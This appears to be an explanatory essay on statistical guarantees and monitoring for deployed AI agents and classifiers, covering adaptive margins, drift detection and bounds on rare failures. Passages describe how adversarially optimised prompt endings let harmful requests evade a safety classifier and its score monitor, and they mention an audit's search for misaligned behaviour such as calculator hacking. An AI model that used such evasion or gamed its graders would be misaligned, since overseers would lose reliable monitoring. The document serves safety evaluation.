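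If the error distribution jumps N times in T jobs, regret grows no faster than √((N + 1)T), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With four jumps in 10,000 jobs, this is about 224 in total, or an average of 2.2 percentage points per job. For gradual drift, the bound is √T + V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V is the total movement of the error distribution. Liang and colleagues prove that no method that sets its margin from past errors can do much better in the worst case.

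On simulated streams of 10,000 cases with sudden changes, gradual changes or none, DriftOCP did about as well as ACI did with its best step size, chosen in hindsight. ACI had its usual trade-off between adjusting quickly and staying stable, and its best step size was different for each kind of drift.

However, the simulations used a much lower alarm threshold than the proof. With no earlier alarm, the seventh round starts at job 1,093 and lasts 2,187 jobs. Under the proof's formula, an alarm in that round would take about 6,000 exceedances in a row, which is impossible because the round has too few jobs. The simulations used a fixed threshold of 4, which 20 exceedances in a row would cross. The fixed-threshold version looks promising, but the theorem does not cover it. It also does not cover errors that come in runs, such as those from a slow network, because they are not independent.

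### Coverage for each kind of job

A margin can also be right on average but wrong for one kind of work. In the opening example, 2.5% of repairs and 40% of conversions exceeded the margin. An operator might therefore want 90% coverage for every possible set of job details.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why this is impossible without further assumptions. If the details include something continuous, such as the exact size of a database, the log almost certainly contains no job identical to the next one. Similar jobs don't help, because without assumptions the errors could jump at exactly the next job's size. By a theorem in Angelopoulos and colleagues, if a method guarantees coverage anyway, its 90% range must include every conceivable running time with at least 90% probability.

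Leaving out small groups barely helps. Suppose the operator wants 90% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 5% of jobs. The operator could set a 99.5% margin for all jobs, so that errors exceed the margin on only 0.5% of them. Even if those jobs all fell in one group with 5% of the jobs, the margin would still cover 90% of that group. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee can do essentially better, as measured by the expected width of its ranges. The 99.5% margin also requires at least 199 logged errors.

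The operator can instead choose a few groups in advance and, if they don't overlap, keep a separate log and margin for each. With 80 repairs and 20 conversions, the 90% margins are the 73rd smallest repair error and the 19th smallest conversion error. Each type then has its own guarantee, as long as errors within the type are exchangeable. But splitting the log makes coverage less precise. For independent errors, the standard deviation of true coverage is about 3 percentage points for repairs and 6 for conversions. Coverage can still be poor for a subset of conversions, such as those of very large databases.

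Groups such as "conversions" and "Monday jobs" overlap. The operator could give each job the largest margin from any of its groups, but this tends to reserve too much. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes how to fit one margin formula to overlapping groups from a log. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) instead extends ACI. Each group has its own allowance, and a job's margin is the sum of its groups' allowances. When a Monday conversion exceeds its margin, both the Monday and the conversion allowances rise.

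This method controls the exceedance rate in every chosen group under any drift, but slowly. The proven limit on a group's surplus grows like the square root of the total number of jobs. After 10,000 jobs the limit is 100, before constants, which is too loose to be useful for a group with only 100 jobs. In the paper's experiments, the allowances that determine the limit grew much more slowly than the proof allows.

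### The size of an exceedance

Coverage is the same whether a job overruns its reservation by one minute or by fifty. Suppose two agents each exceed a 20-minute margin on 10 of 100 jobs. Those ten errors average 24 minutes for one agent and 55 for the other. Both agents have 90% coverage, so by that measure alone the 20-minute margin suits them equally well.

*Expected shortfall*, a measure from finance, is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α at 10%, it is 24 minutes for the first agent and 55 for the second, so an operator using it as the margin would reserve far more time for the second. But the estimate uses only ten of the 100 errors, so a few bad nights can change it a lot.

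The operator can instead limit the expected loss over all jobs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, generalise split conformal prediction to any loss that has a maximum B and never increases as the margin grows. The operator takes the smallest margin for which

(total loss in the log with that margin + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

The loss here is the number of minutes by which a job overruns its reservation, and B is 60, the overnight limit on overruns. With 199 logged jobs and an average limit of one minute per job, the total logged overrun plus 60 must not exceed 200. The operator therefore picks the smallest margin that would have kept the total overrun across the 199 jobs to at most 140 minutes.

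Adding 60 counts the next job as the worst possible, so the margin is at least as large as the one the operator would choose if the next job were already in the log. Under exchangeability, the next job is equally likely to be any of the 200, so its expected loss is at most their average, which is within the limit. If the loss is 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

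In a test on medical images, the method was set to miss at most 10% of the area of gut growths on average. It missed 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the images. Random splitting makes the images exchangeable, so the test doesn't show how the method performs under drift. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to data that aren't exchangeable.

The method can fail completely if a larger margin sometimes increases the loss, as it can when the operator counts idle minutes as well as overruns. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that with m candidate margins and n logged jobs, the expected loss exceeds the limit by an amount of order √(log m ÷ n). For 61 candidates and 199 jobs, this is about 14% of the maximum loss, ignoring constant factors, so the guarantee is weak unless the log is much longer. A limit on expected loss also restricts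 only the average, so one 60-minute overrun in every 60 jobs meets a limit of one minute.

*Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* adjusts an adaptive margin according to how far each error was from it, so a 50-minute overrun changes the margin more than a one-minute overrun. This helps the margin adapt faster, but the guarantee still covers only how often errors exceed the margin, not by how much.

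### In defence of average guarantees

The main argument for average guarantees is that they hold when every other assumption fails. Separate margins for repairs and conversions depend on exchangeability within each type, conformal risk control depends on exchangeable losses, and the regret bounds require independent outcomes. If a provider replaces the model without notice, the operator may not meet any of these conditions. Bastani and colleagues criticise average coverage on its own, yet they designed their method to work even when an adversary chooses the data, so that it would withstand unanticipated shifts.

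The cheating rule is only an example of what the guarantee permits. Nobody would use it on purpose, and an adaptive margin that changes in small steps can't jump between zero and an hour as this rule does. An operator can rule out useless margins more firmly by limiting their size.

For the overnight jobs, the operator could set a minimum margin of 5 minutes and reset the margin to 5 whenever the update would take it lower. This can only reduce the number of exceedances, so the upper bound on the exceedance rate still holds. The operator loses only the assurance that exceedances won't be too rare. A maximum margin of 60 minutes also preserves the upper bound, because no job can overrun by more than that, but a lower maximum would break the guarantee.

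The minimum also keeps the margin from falling so far in quiet periods that a long run of exceedances can follow. With a step of 6 minutes, the margin stays between 5 and 65.4 minutes, so any stretch of jobs can have at most 60.4 ÷ 6, or about 10, exceedances beyond the 10% target. A week of 100 jobs can then have no more than 20 exceedances under any drift, provided each outcome arrives before the next job. At 30 minutes each, 20 exceedances would use all ten spare hours. However, the margin rises by 5.4 minutes after each exceedance and falls by 0.6 after each job without one, so it fluctuates more when nothing has changed.

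## Can the operator notice a change in time?

An operator who keeps a fixed margin until an alarm sounds bears the consequences of every exceedance before it. A monitor needs some exceedances as evidence, so its alarm is delayed even when the monitor works perfectly.

### How long a counting monitor takes

Suppose the operator accepts exceedances on 1% of jobs and the true rate rises to 3%. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is a simple way to monitor for such a rise. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes it as a test of whether a hospital's failure rate has increased. The chart tracks a running score that rises with each exceedance, falls with each job without one, and never drops below zero.

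Each step is the natural log of the outcome's probability at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. An exceedance is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, so its step is ln 3, or 1.099. A job without an exceedance is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so its step is ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.0204. The first step is about 54 times the size of the second, so the operator can add 54 points for an exceedance and subtract 1 for any other job.

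If the alarm level is 200 points, it takes at least four exceedances fairly close together to reach it. Solving for the expected waiting time gives an average of 264 jobs at a rate of 3%, starting from a score of zero. At a rate of 1%, a false alarm comes after about 8,500 jobs on average. In calendar time:

| | 20 jobs a day | 2,000 jobs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay (264 jobs) | 13 days | 3 hours |
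| Average time to a false alarm (8,500 jobs) | 14 months | 4 days |

One false alarm every four days would probably be too many for the busier operator. Raising the alarm level to 430 points makes false alarms about 100 times rarer and lengthens the delay to about 620 jobs, or seven hours.

With a higher volume of jobs, the operator notices a change in fewer days, but just as many exceedances happen first. The 264 jobs contain about eight exceedances on average, five more than at the old rate, whether they take three hours or 13 days. Larger changes take fewer jobs to notice. If the rate jumped to 10%, the 200-point monitor would need only about 50.

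### A monitor that raised an alarm in every run

These figures assume that exceedances are independent. Han and Qu tested a martingale monitor in a system where exceedances were not independent. In that system, a pre-trained model forecasts five public data streams, including weather, electricity and traffic. A Kalman filter (a standard method for updating estimates from noisy data) corrects the forecasts as new data arrive. The monitor compares the filter's errors with the error size the filter predicts. After an alarm, the filter adapts faster for a while.

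Each of three versions of the system ran on every stream with three forecasting models and three random seeds, for a total of 135 runs. At a false-alarm probability of 5%, about 7 runs should have raised an alarm. All 135 did, and the median first alarm came at step 460, in streams at least 12,922 steps long.

Real weather and traffic do change, so some of those alarms could have been correct. Han and Qu therefore also tested the monitor on artificial data without any drift:

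| Data | Runs with an alarm | Expected at most |
|---|---|---|
| Real streams | 135 of 135 | about 7 |
| Independent scores, fed directly to the monitor | 0 or 1 of 60, depending on the set-up | 3 |
| Drift-free data, processed by the whole system | 60 of 60 | 3 |

The monitor worked well on independent scores, so its code was not the main problem. It failed when the scores came from a system that kept adjusting itself, even though the data had not drifted.

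The martingale guarantee requires each bet to be fair given everything that happened before. Suppose a congested network slows the overnight jobs for two weeks at a time. Over a year the p-values may still be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they stay low during each slow spell. If they stay near 0.1, the bet described earlier multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.4 per job, and nine jobs turn 1 unit into more than 20. This sets off the alarm before the bettor starts losing in the faster weeks.

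Han and Qu's system had at least two sources of such dependence. At every step it forecast the next 96 values, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 targets, and one strange reading could affect 96 errors in a row. An operator who logs a seven-day average every day creates the same kind of overlap. The filter also used past errors to predict the size of the next one. The experiments do not show which source mattered more. Two other detectors built on the same bets, one of them a CUSUM, also raised alarms in all 135 runs.

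### When the response makes the error worse

The false alarms did harm because the filter's response to them made its errors larger. On the weather stream, the monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps during a period of unusually large errors. Each alarm multiplied the filter's assumed rate of change in conditions by up to ten and partly reset its uncertainty estimate. With one forecasting model, the squared error at the worst step reached about 115,000, roughly 12 times the 9,800 reached by the same filter without the monitor. With the other two models, all six runs went so far wrong at this step that the test stopped them.

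Han and Qu traced the damage to the reset, since faster adaptation alone left the final error close to that of the unmonitored filter. The damage also depended on immediate feedback. When outcomes arrived 96 steps late, no run had to be stopped, although the monitored filter still did worse overall than the unmonitored one.

The most useful part of the system was a rule that limits how much a single extreme reading can change the filter. On one stream, artificial spikes more than quadrupled the plain filter's error but raised the error with the rule by only 15%. The rule has no statistical guarantee, and Han and Qu recommend testing such parts separately so that nobody attributes their benefits to the parts that have one.

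They also ask anyone who claims a false-alarm guarantee to test the deployed monitor on data without drift, for as many steps as it will run in practice, and report the number of alarms. An operator could do this in two stages, first feeding shuffled errors to the monitor to check the code, then running unchanged jobs through the whole system to check whether the real errors are close enough to exchangeable. Sixty runs without an alarm show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm probability is below about 5%, which isn't enough to confirm a target of 1%.

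The study covers a single design with heavily overlapping forecasts, so it doesn't show that martingale monitors usually fail. Forecasts in a log of separate overnight jobs don't overlap this way, but the log could still contain slow spells. It also has a similar feedback loop if the forecaster learns from its recent errors.

### Monitoring scores when outcomes are slow

Some operators can't wait for outcomes. For example, a safety classifier screens messages to a chatbot and gives each one a probability of being harmful, but finding out whether it was right requires someone to review the message, which can take days or weeks. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored these probabilities instead of waiting for reviews.

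The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from before deployment. For every possible score, it compares the share of each set at or below that score, and it raises an alarm if the largest gap passes a threshold. Leong tested the monitor on four classifiers and five kinds of change, with 20 random seeds and both sample sizes, for 800 runs in total. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as reworded harmful requests, known jailbreaks, or harmful requests in Singlish (Singaporean English).

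The monitor raised an alarm in every run, but Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a matching run without a change had no alarm. By this standard, it detected the change in 86.8% of runs. The average delay with the shorter window was 39.7 prompts. Averages ranged from 23.5 prompts for one classifier on jailbreaks to 93.9 for another on Singlish. False-alarm rates were between 2% and 9.5% per run of 500 prompts, though the runs used to check them shared some prompts with those used to set the threshold.

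The delay is much shorter than the 264 jobs in the earlier example because the change was larger. Nearly all prompts went from harmless to harmful at once, while a rise in exceedances from 1% to 3% affects only two jobs in a hundred. In a simulation where only some of the traffic changed, the score monitor detected the change reliably only when it affected at least 20% of the traffic. A CUSUM on the scores could detect a change in 4% of the traffic, but took about 930 prompts to do so, compared with 88 when 12% changed.

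Ordinary variation in traffic caused many more false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. On mixed traffic, the CUSUM raised false alarms in nearly every run of one experiment but in 6.6% of runs in another, and Leong did not resolve the discrepancy.

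Scores can also look normal when the classifier is wrong. Leong used 22 harmful prompts whose machine-optimised endings made one classifier rate them as safe. The monitor on that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs because they scored as low as harmless prompts. A score monitor can therefore give early warning that inputs have changed, but it can't show that errors have stayed small. None of the 800 runs measured whether the classifiers had become less accurate.

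### Late and missing outcomes

An operator who monitors exceedances directly also has to wait for each outcome to arrive. In hospital monitoring, an operation counts as a failure if the patient has a bad outcome within a fixed number of days. With a 30-day period and 20 jobs a day, an alarm that needs 13 days of outcomes comes 43 days after the change. The 600 jobs done in the extra 30 days would contain about 18 exceedances at a rate of 3%. As with adaptive margins, late feedback does most harm when bad spells are short.

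Good and bad outcomes may also take different amounts of time to reach the log. A job that finishes on time is logged before one that overruns, so the latest entries include too many good outcomes. The operator can correct this by counting only jobs old enough for their outcome to be certain. For running times, a faster option is to log an exceedance as soon as a job passes its reservation.

Jobs that a hard limit cuts off need the same care. Suppose a log has 199 errors, eight of them from jobs stopped at the 60-minute limit. If the operator records these eight as 60, they take the eight highest ranks, and the 95% margin is the 190th smallest error, as it would be if the jobs had run to the end. If the operator drops them, 191 errors remain and the margin falls to the 183rd smallest.

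Missing outcomes leave a much wider range of possible exceedance rates. Suppose 900 of 1,000 jobs have a recorded outcome and nine of these are exceedances, a rate of 1%. If none of the missing jobs was an exceedance, the true rate is 0.9%, and if all of them were, it is 10.9%. The recorded rate is a fair estimate only if outcomes go missing for reasons unrelated to the errors. That is unlikely if, for example, an agent that crashes also fails to write its log entry. Bank supervisors avoid the problem by counting a day with missing data as an exception.

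### Jobs that the margin keeps out of the log

A margin can keep some outcomes out of the log by changing which jobs the operator accepts. Suppose the operator accepts a job only if its forecast plus the margin fits into a 60-minute slot. With a 15-minute margin, a database conversion forecast to take 40 minutes is accepted. After several conversions overrun, the operator raises the margin to 25 minutes, which rules out every job with a forecast above 35. The exceedance rate falls, partly because the margin is wider and partly because the hardest jobs are no longer accepted. If the operator then narrows the margin again because the record has improved, the conversions return with the same errors as before.

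The gap can also keep a margin too cautious for too long. If the provider releases a model that forecasts conversions accurately, the operator won't find out, because no conversions run. The same problem arises with the steps that Besanson's token limiter refuses. Similarly, banks have no repayment records for the applicants they turn down. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) notes that a lending rule affects who receives credit, and therefore which defaults the bank later uses to retrain the rule.

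The operator can estimate how often refused jobs would exceed the margin by running a random sample of them, perhaps on a copy of the database or when the machine is free. Suppose 20 of 1,000 accepted jobs exceeded the margin, and the operator ran 20 of 200 refused jobs and found that six of those 20 exceeded it. Each sampled job represents ten refused ones, so the estimate for all 200 is 60 exceedances. The overall rate is then 80 in 1,200, or 6.7%, compared with 2% in the ordinary log. The small sample makes this estimate rough, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

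The operator knows these weights exactly from the sampling rate and can also use them to correct a conformal margin with the method of Tibshirani and colleagues. The sample has to include every kind of refused job, so the operator has to decide whether the information is worth the risk of running those jobs.

### Margins that change the errors

Even a complete log can be a poor guide to future errors if the margin changes how people and machines behave. Staff who know that a job has an hour reserved may add work to it, and an agent that can see how much time is reserved may run extra checks. Pedestrians may cut in front of a robot more often if it leaves more room around itself, which makes their movements harder to predict.

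Suppose the 95th percentile of the errors is 20 minutes when the agent has no slack, and the agent uses up a fixed share of whatever slack it gets. With a share of one half, a 20-minute margin makes every job run 10 minutes longer. The 95th percentile is now 30 minutes, so the margin is too small, and raising it to 30 increases the errors again. The table shows four successive margins when the operator resets the margin to the 95th percentile each time:

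| Share of slack used | Successive margins (minutes) | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 20, 30, 35, 37.5 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 20, 38, 54, 69 | 200 |
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | Never |
| −0.5 | 20, 10, 15, 12.5 | 13.3 |
| −1 | 20, 0, 20, 0 | Never |

A negative share means a larger margin makes errors smaller. This could happen if longer reservations leave fewer jobs running at once, so that each finishes sooner. The margin then swings above and below its final value before settling, or never settles if the effect is strong enough.

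An exceedance monitor can miss this kind of growth. With a share of 0.9, an adaptive margin could climb slowly from 20 minutes towards 200 while exceedances stay close to 5%. The operator would have to track the running times or the margin to see that something was wrong.

The operator can measure the effect by telling the agent at random that it has 60 or 90 minutes. If running times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, 100 jobs in each group are enough to estimate the difference between the averages to within about 4 minutes. A difference of 15 minutes would mean that the agent uses about half of the extra slack. The simplest remedy is to stop showing the agent its reservation, which brings the share of extra slack it uses back to zero. This remedy isn't possible for a robot, because others can see how it moves.

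### When repeated recalibration settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that affect what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining on that data would return the same model.

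Their main theorem says that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the training loss, and β is the most the loss's slope can change when the parameters or the data change by one unit. After each retraining, the distance to the stable point is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. For squared error γ/β is 1, so this bound guarantees convergence only if the data move less than the model does. In the table above, margins likewise settle only when the share is between −1 and 1.

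The theorem does not directly cover a margin set at a percentile, because such a margin minimises the newsvendor cost, which has a sharp corner and no curvature. The margins in the table behave so simply because every error shifts by the same amount. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of their conditions is missing, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses this. With finite data, their guarantee for retraining requires ε to be below half of γ/β. They also assume that the same model always produces the same data, so their results do not cover drift from any other cause.

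A stable result can still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining settles at the worst possible model, measured by the loss on the data that model produces. The 200-minute margin in the table is a milder case. It is valid and stable, but an operator who hid the reservation from the agent would need a margin of only 20 minutes.

Mahrous and Di Pietro ask how much data an operator needs for a conformal margin to be valid at the stable point. They use a sensitivity L, such that the total variation distance between the data from two models is at most L times the difference between the models. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every such case without sometimes giving a range that includes every possible outcome. If L is below 1, the data needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/(1 − L)², so an operator needs about four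 times as much data when L is 0.5 as when L is 0, and about 100 times as much when L is 0.9.

They work out L for a bank that lends to everyone whose credit score is above a cut-off between 0 and 1. Suppose a loan changes an applicant's chance of repaying by at most 10 percentage points, and the density of applicants is never above 2, so at most 2% of them fall in any band 0.01 wide. Then L is at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Moving the cut-off by 0.05 changes the probability of any event by at most 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or one percentage point, so coverage would hardly change.

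### Allowing for the shift in advance

Waiting for the margin to settle leaves the operator exposed in the meantime. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, instead add an allowance for the shift that each new margin will cause. Their robots run a batch of missions with the current margin and calculate a high percentile q of the errors. The new margin must then satisfy

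new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − old margin|,

where κ is the most that an error can grow when the margin changes by one unit. If no margin satisfies this, the robots go back to a cautious starting margin.

Suppose the old margin for the overnight jobs is 60 minutes, q is 20 minutes and κ is 0.5. The smallest margin that satisfies the rule is 33.3 minutes, a cut of 26.7, because 20 + 0.5 × 26.7 = 33.3. If q is still 20 after the next batch, the margin falls to 24.4 and then to 21.5. The margin ends up close to 20, as it would with a single cut, but each step leaves room for the errors to grow. If κ is 1 or more and the margin has become too small, the rule can't raise it, because every extra minute of margin could add at least a minute of error. The robots then have to return to the starting margin.

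With enough missions, the method guarantees the target coverage for the next missions at a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee requires independent missions from an unchanging distribution, a correct κ, and a starting margin that is cautious enough.

Cherenson and Panagou tested the method only in simulation. In one test, six drones of two types shared a load, and the margin allowed for the difference between commanded and actual force. After five rounds of 500 missions, coverage was 99.93% for the lighter drones and 96.11% for the heavier ones, against a target of 90%. The margin for the lighter drones had fallen from 1.5 newtons to 0.16, while the margin for the heavier ones had barely changed, at 1.48.

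In a second test, ground robots and drones had to keep formation around obstacles. The full method stayed above its 90% target. A version with κ set to zero fell below the target and had more collisions, and a version that kept the margins from the first round did much worse still. The allowance therefore helped, though the high coverage in the first test suggests it can be larger than necessary.

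Cherenson and Panagou derived κ for the drones carrying a load from the equations of motion and known limits on the disturbances. An operator of a language model has no such equations. Randomised reservations could show how much errors grow on average, but the proof requires a κ that no mission will exceed.

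## What can a log say about rare and severe failures?

A monitor can respond only to failures that happen often enough to be counted. When a failure is so severe that the operator can't accept even one, the log usually contains no such failures, and the operator has to decide how much their absence proves.

### The rule of three

Suppose the overnight agent has finished n jobs without ever deleting a database. If the jobs are independent and each has the same probability p of ending that way, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The operator looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

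(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the failure probability after n clean cases is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 500 clean jobs the bound is 0.6%, so the operator still can't rule out a rate of one deleted database per 167 jobs. The 59-case rule for reactor accidents is the same calculation with the failure probability fixed at 5%.

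A clean log of one million conversations gives a bound of three in a million. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a probability of

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

of appearing in that log at all. Williams and colleagues give this case as a limitation of deployment simulation. If the provider then serves a billion conversations, the failure will occur about 100 times. To get the bound down to one in ten million, the provider would need 30 million clean conversations.

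The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p/2)ⁿ and the bound doubles to 6/n.

### OpenAI's detection threshold

A single odd reply is easy to overlook, so an auditor may need several examples to recognise a new type of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues allowed for this when they predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour above a certain rate. They assumed that their audit would find every new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that at most ten new types existed. To limit the chance of missing any of them to 5%, they allowed each type a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

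A type that averages ten occurrences isn't common enough, because it would occur fewer than ten times about 46% of the time. The average has to be 20 before that chance drops to 0.5%. With about 700,000 responses, the threshold is therefore 20/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000 (about 0.003%). This is nearly seven times the bound from the rule of three, which requires only one occurrence of one type.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour, but it could have missed one that would still occur many times in deployment. A type that occurs once per 100,000 responses would have had only a 17% chance of appearing at least ten times in the sample, yet it would occur about 1,000 times in 100 million responses.

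The assumption that the audit misses no fault that occurs more than ten times is hard to check. The evidence for it is that the audit found calculator hacking in retrospect, but Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. An auditor who doesn't regard a behaviour as a fault won't flag it, however many examples there are.

### Reliability from operating experience

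Safety engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that a civil airliner have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They consider the requirement reasonable because an aircraft probably has many critical systems.

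The fleet in this example flies about 100 million hours over its entire working life. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate meets the requirement takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or 30 times as many. Even the data the fleet did provide would be available only after passengers had flown.

Finding and fixing faults improves a program's reliability more and more slowly as testing goes on. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units at the 40th failure, after 6,380 units of running time, and 1,054 units at the 130th, after 74,364. Almost 12 times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. They explain that testers tend to meet the common faults first, and that the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In one set of large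 systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, so after each fix the engineers need another long run without a failure before they can trust the program as much as they did. The same is true for customers when a provider retrains a model to remove one kind of misbehaviour.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Real cars will have some fatal crashes, and measuring their death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. At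 the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years.

Less severe outcomes are much easier to test. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. The same 100 cars could drive that far in about two months.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing. An operator who runs 20 jobs a night would need 41 years of failure-free records to show that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, and the agent would have to stay the same throughout.

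### Extrapolating from the worst cases

The main reply to this argument is that a log holds more than a count of failures. If errors can be measured by size, the operator can see how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. The operator can then estimate how rare an error larger than any in the log would be, as the Delta Commission did with its flood records.

An operator can estimate the size of errors too rare to appear in the log by using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The operator ranks the m logged errors and takes k/m as the share of cases at or above the k-th largest. In a log of 1,000 jobs, 1% have errors at least as large as the tenth largest, and 0.1% have errors at least as large as the largest. The operator then plots the logarithm of this share against the size of the error. For many common distributions, the far end of the plot is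 nearly a straight line. The operator fits a line to the largest few errors and extends it to the share of interest, such as one in a million.

Not every tail is straight on such a plot. A *tail parameter*, usually written ξ, describes how it bends. Suppose 1% of jobs overrun their forecast by more than 20 minutes and 0.1% by more than 30. The overruns expected at greater rarity are, in minutes:

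| ξ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 35 | 37.5 | 39 |
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 90 | 169 |

When ξ is 0, each tenfold step in rarity adds 10 minutes to the overrun. At −0.3, each step adds half as much as the one before, and no job overruns by more than about 40 minutes. At 0.3, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and overruns have no maximum. With only the ten largest errors, the standard error of ξ is roughly 1/√10, or about 0.3, so the operator can hardly tell which row applies. Assuming that ξ is 0 makes the estimate more stable but ignores the uncertainty about the shape.

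### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Harmful replies can't be measured by size as overruns can, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) scores each query by its *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's reply shows the behaviour in question. A query that the model almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the researchers can measure this probability before any failure has occurred.

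They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, which assumes that the tail parameter of the scores is 0. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line predicts the same proportional drop for each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

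Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most of the tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute without generating thousands of replies.

They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points.

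They also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer from up to 500,000 queries, with one reply per query. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average factor of about 20. The method did better at estimating how many queries would pass a danger threshold that almost none had passed in the sample. Those estimates were off by an average factor of 6 to 7, while the baseline was off by a factor of 2,000 or more.

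In a smaller, more realistic test, the team generated actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 queries and searched them for a telling keyword. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether that probability would exceed one half.

These results show that developers can use extrapolation to anticipate failures that the test set doesn't contain, but not that the estimates are precise enough to set a strict limit. To allow for estimates that are off by a factor of 50, an operator would have to aim for a failure rate far below the tolerated one. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but this is hard to check. In every test, the sample and the larger set came from the same source, so the measured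 errors don't include the effect of drift.

### Making the failure more common on purpose

Another way to study a rare failure is to make it more common and then correct for having done so. This is called *importance sampling*. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful replies more likely. They sample replies from the unsafe version and give each harmful one the weight

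probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe model.

The sum of these weights divided by the number of samples estimates the original model's rate of harmful replies.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so once in five. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful. If each harmful reply has a weight of 1/2,000, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. An operator who took 500 replies from the original model would see no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

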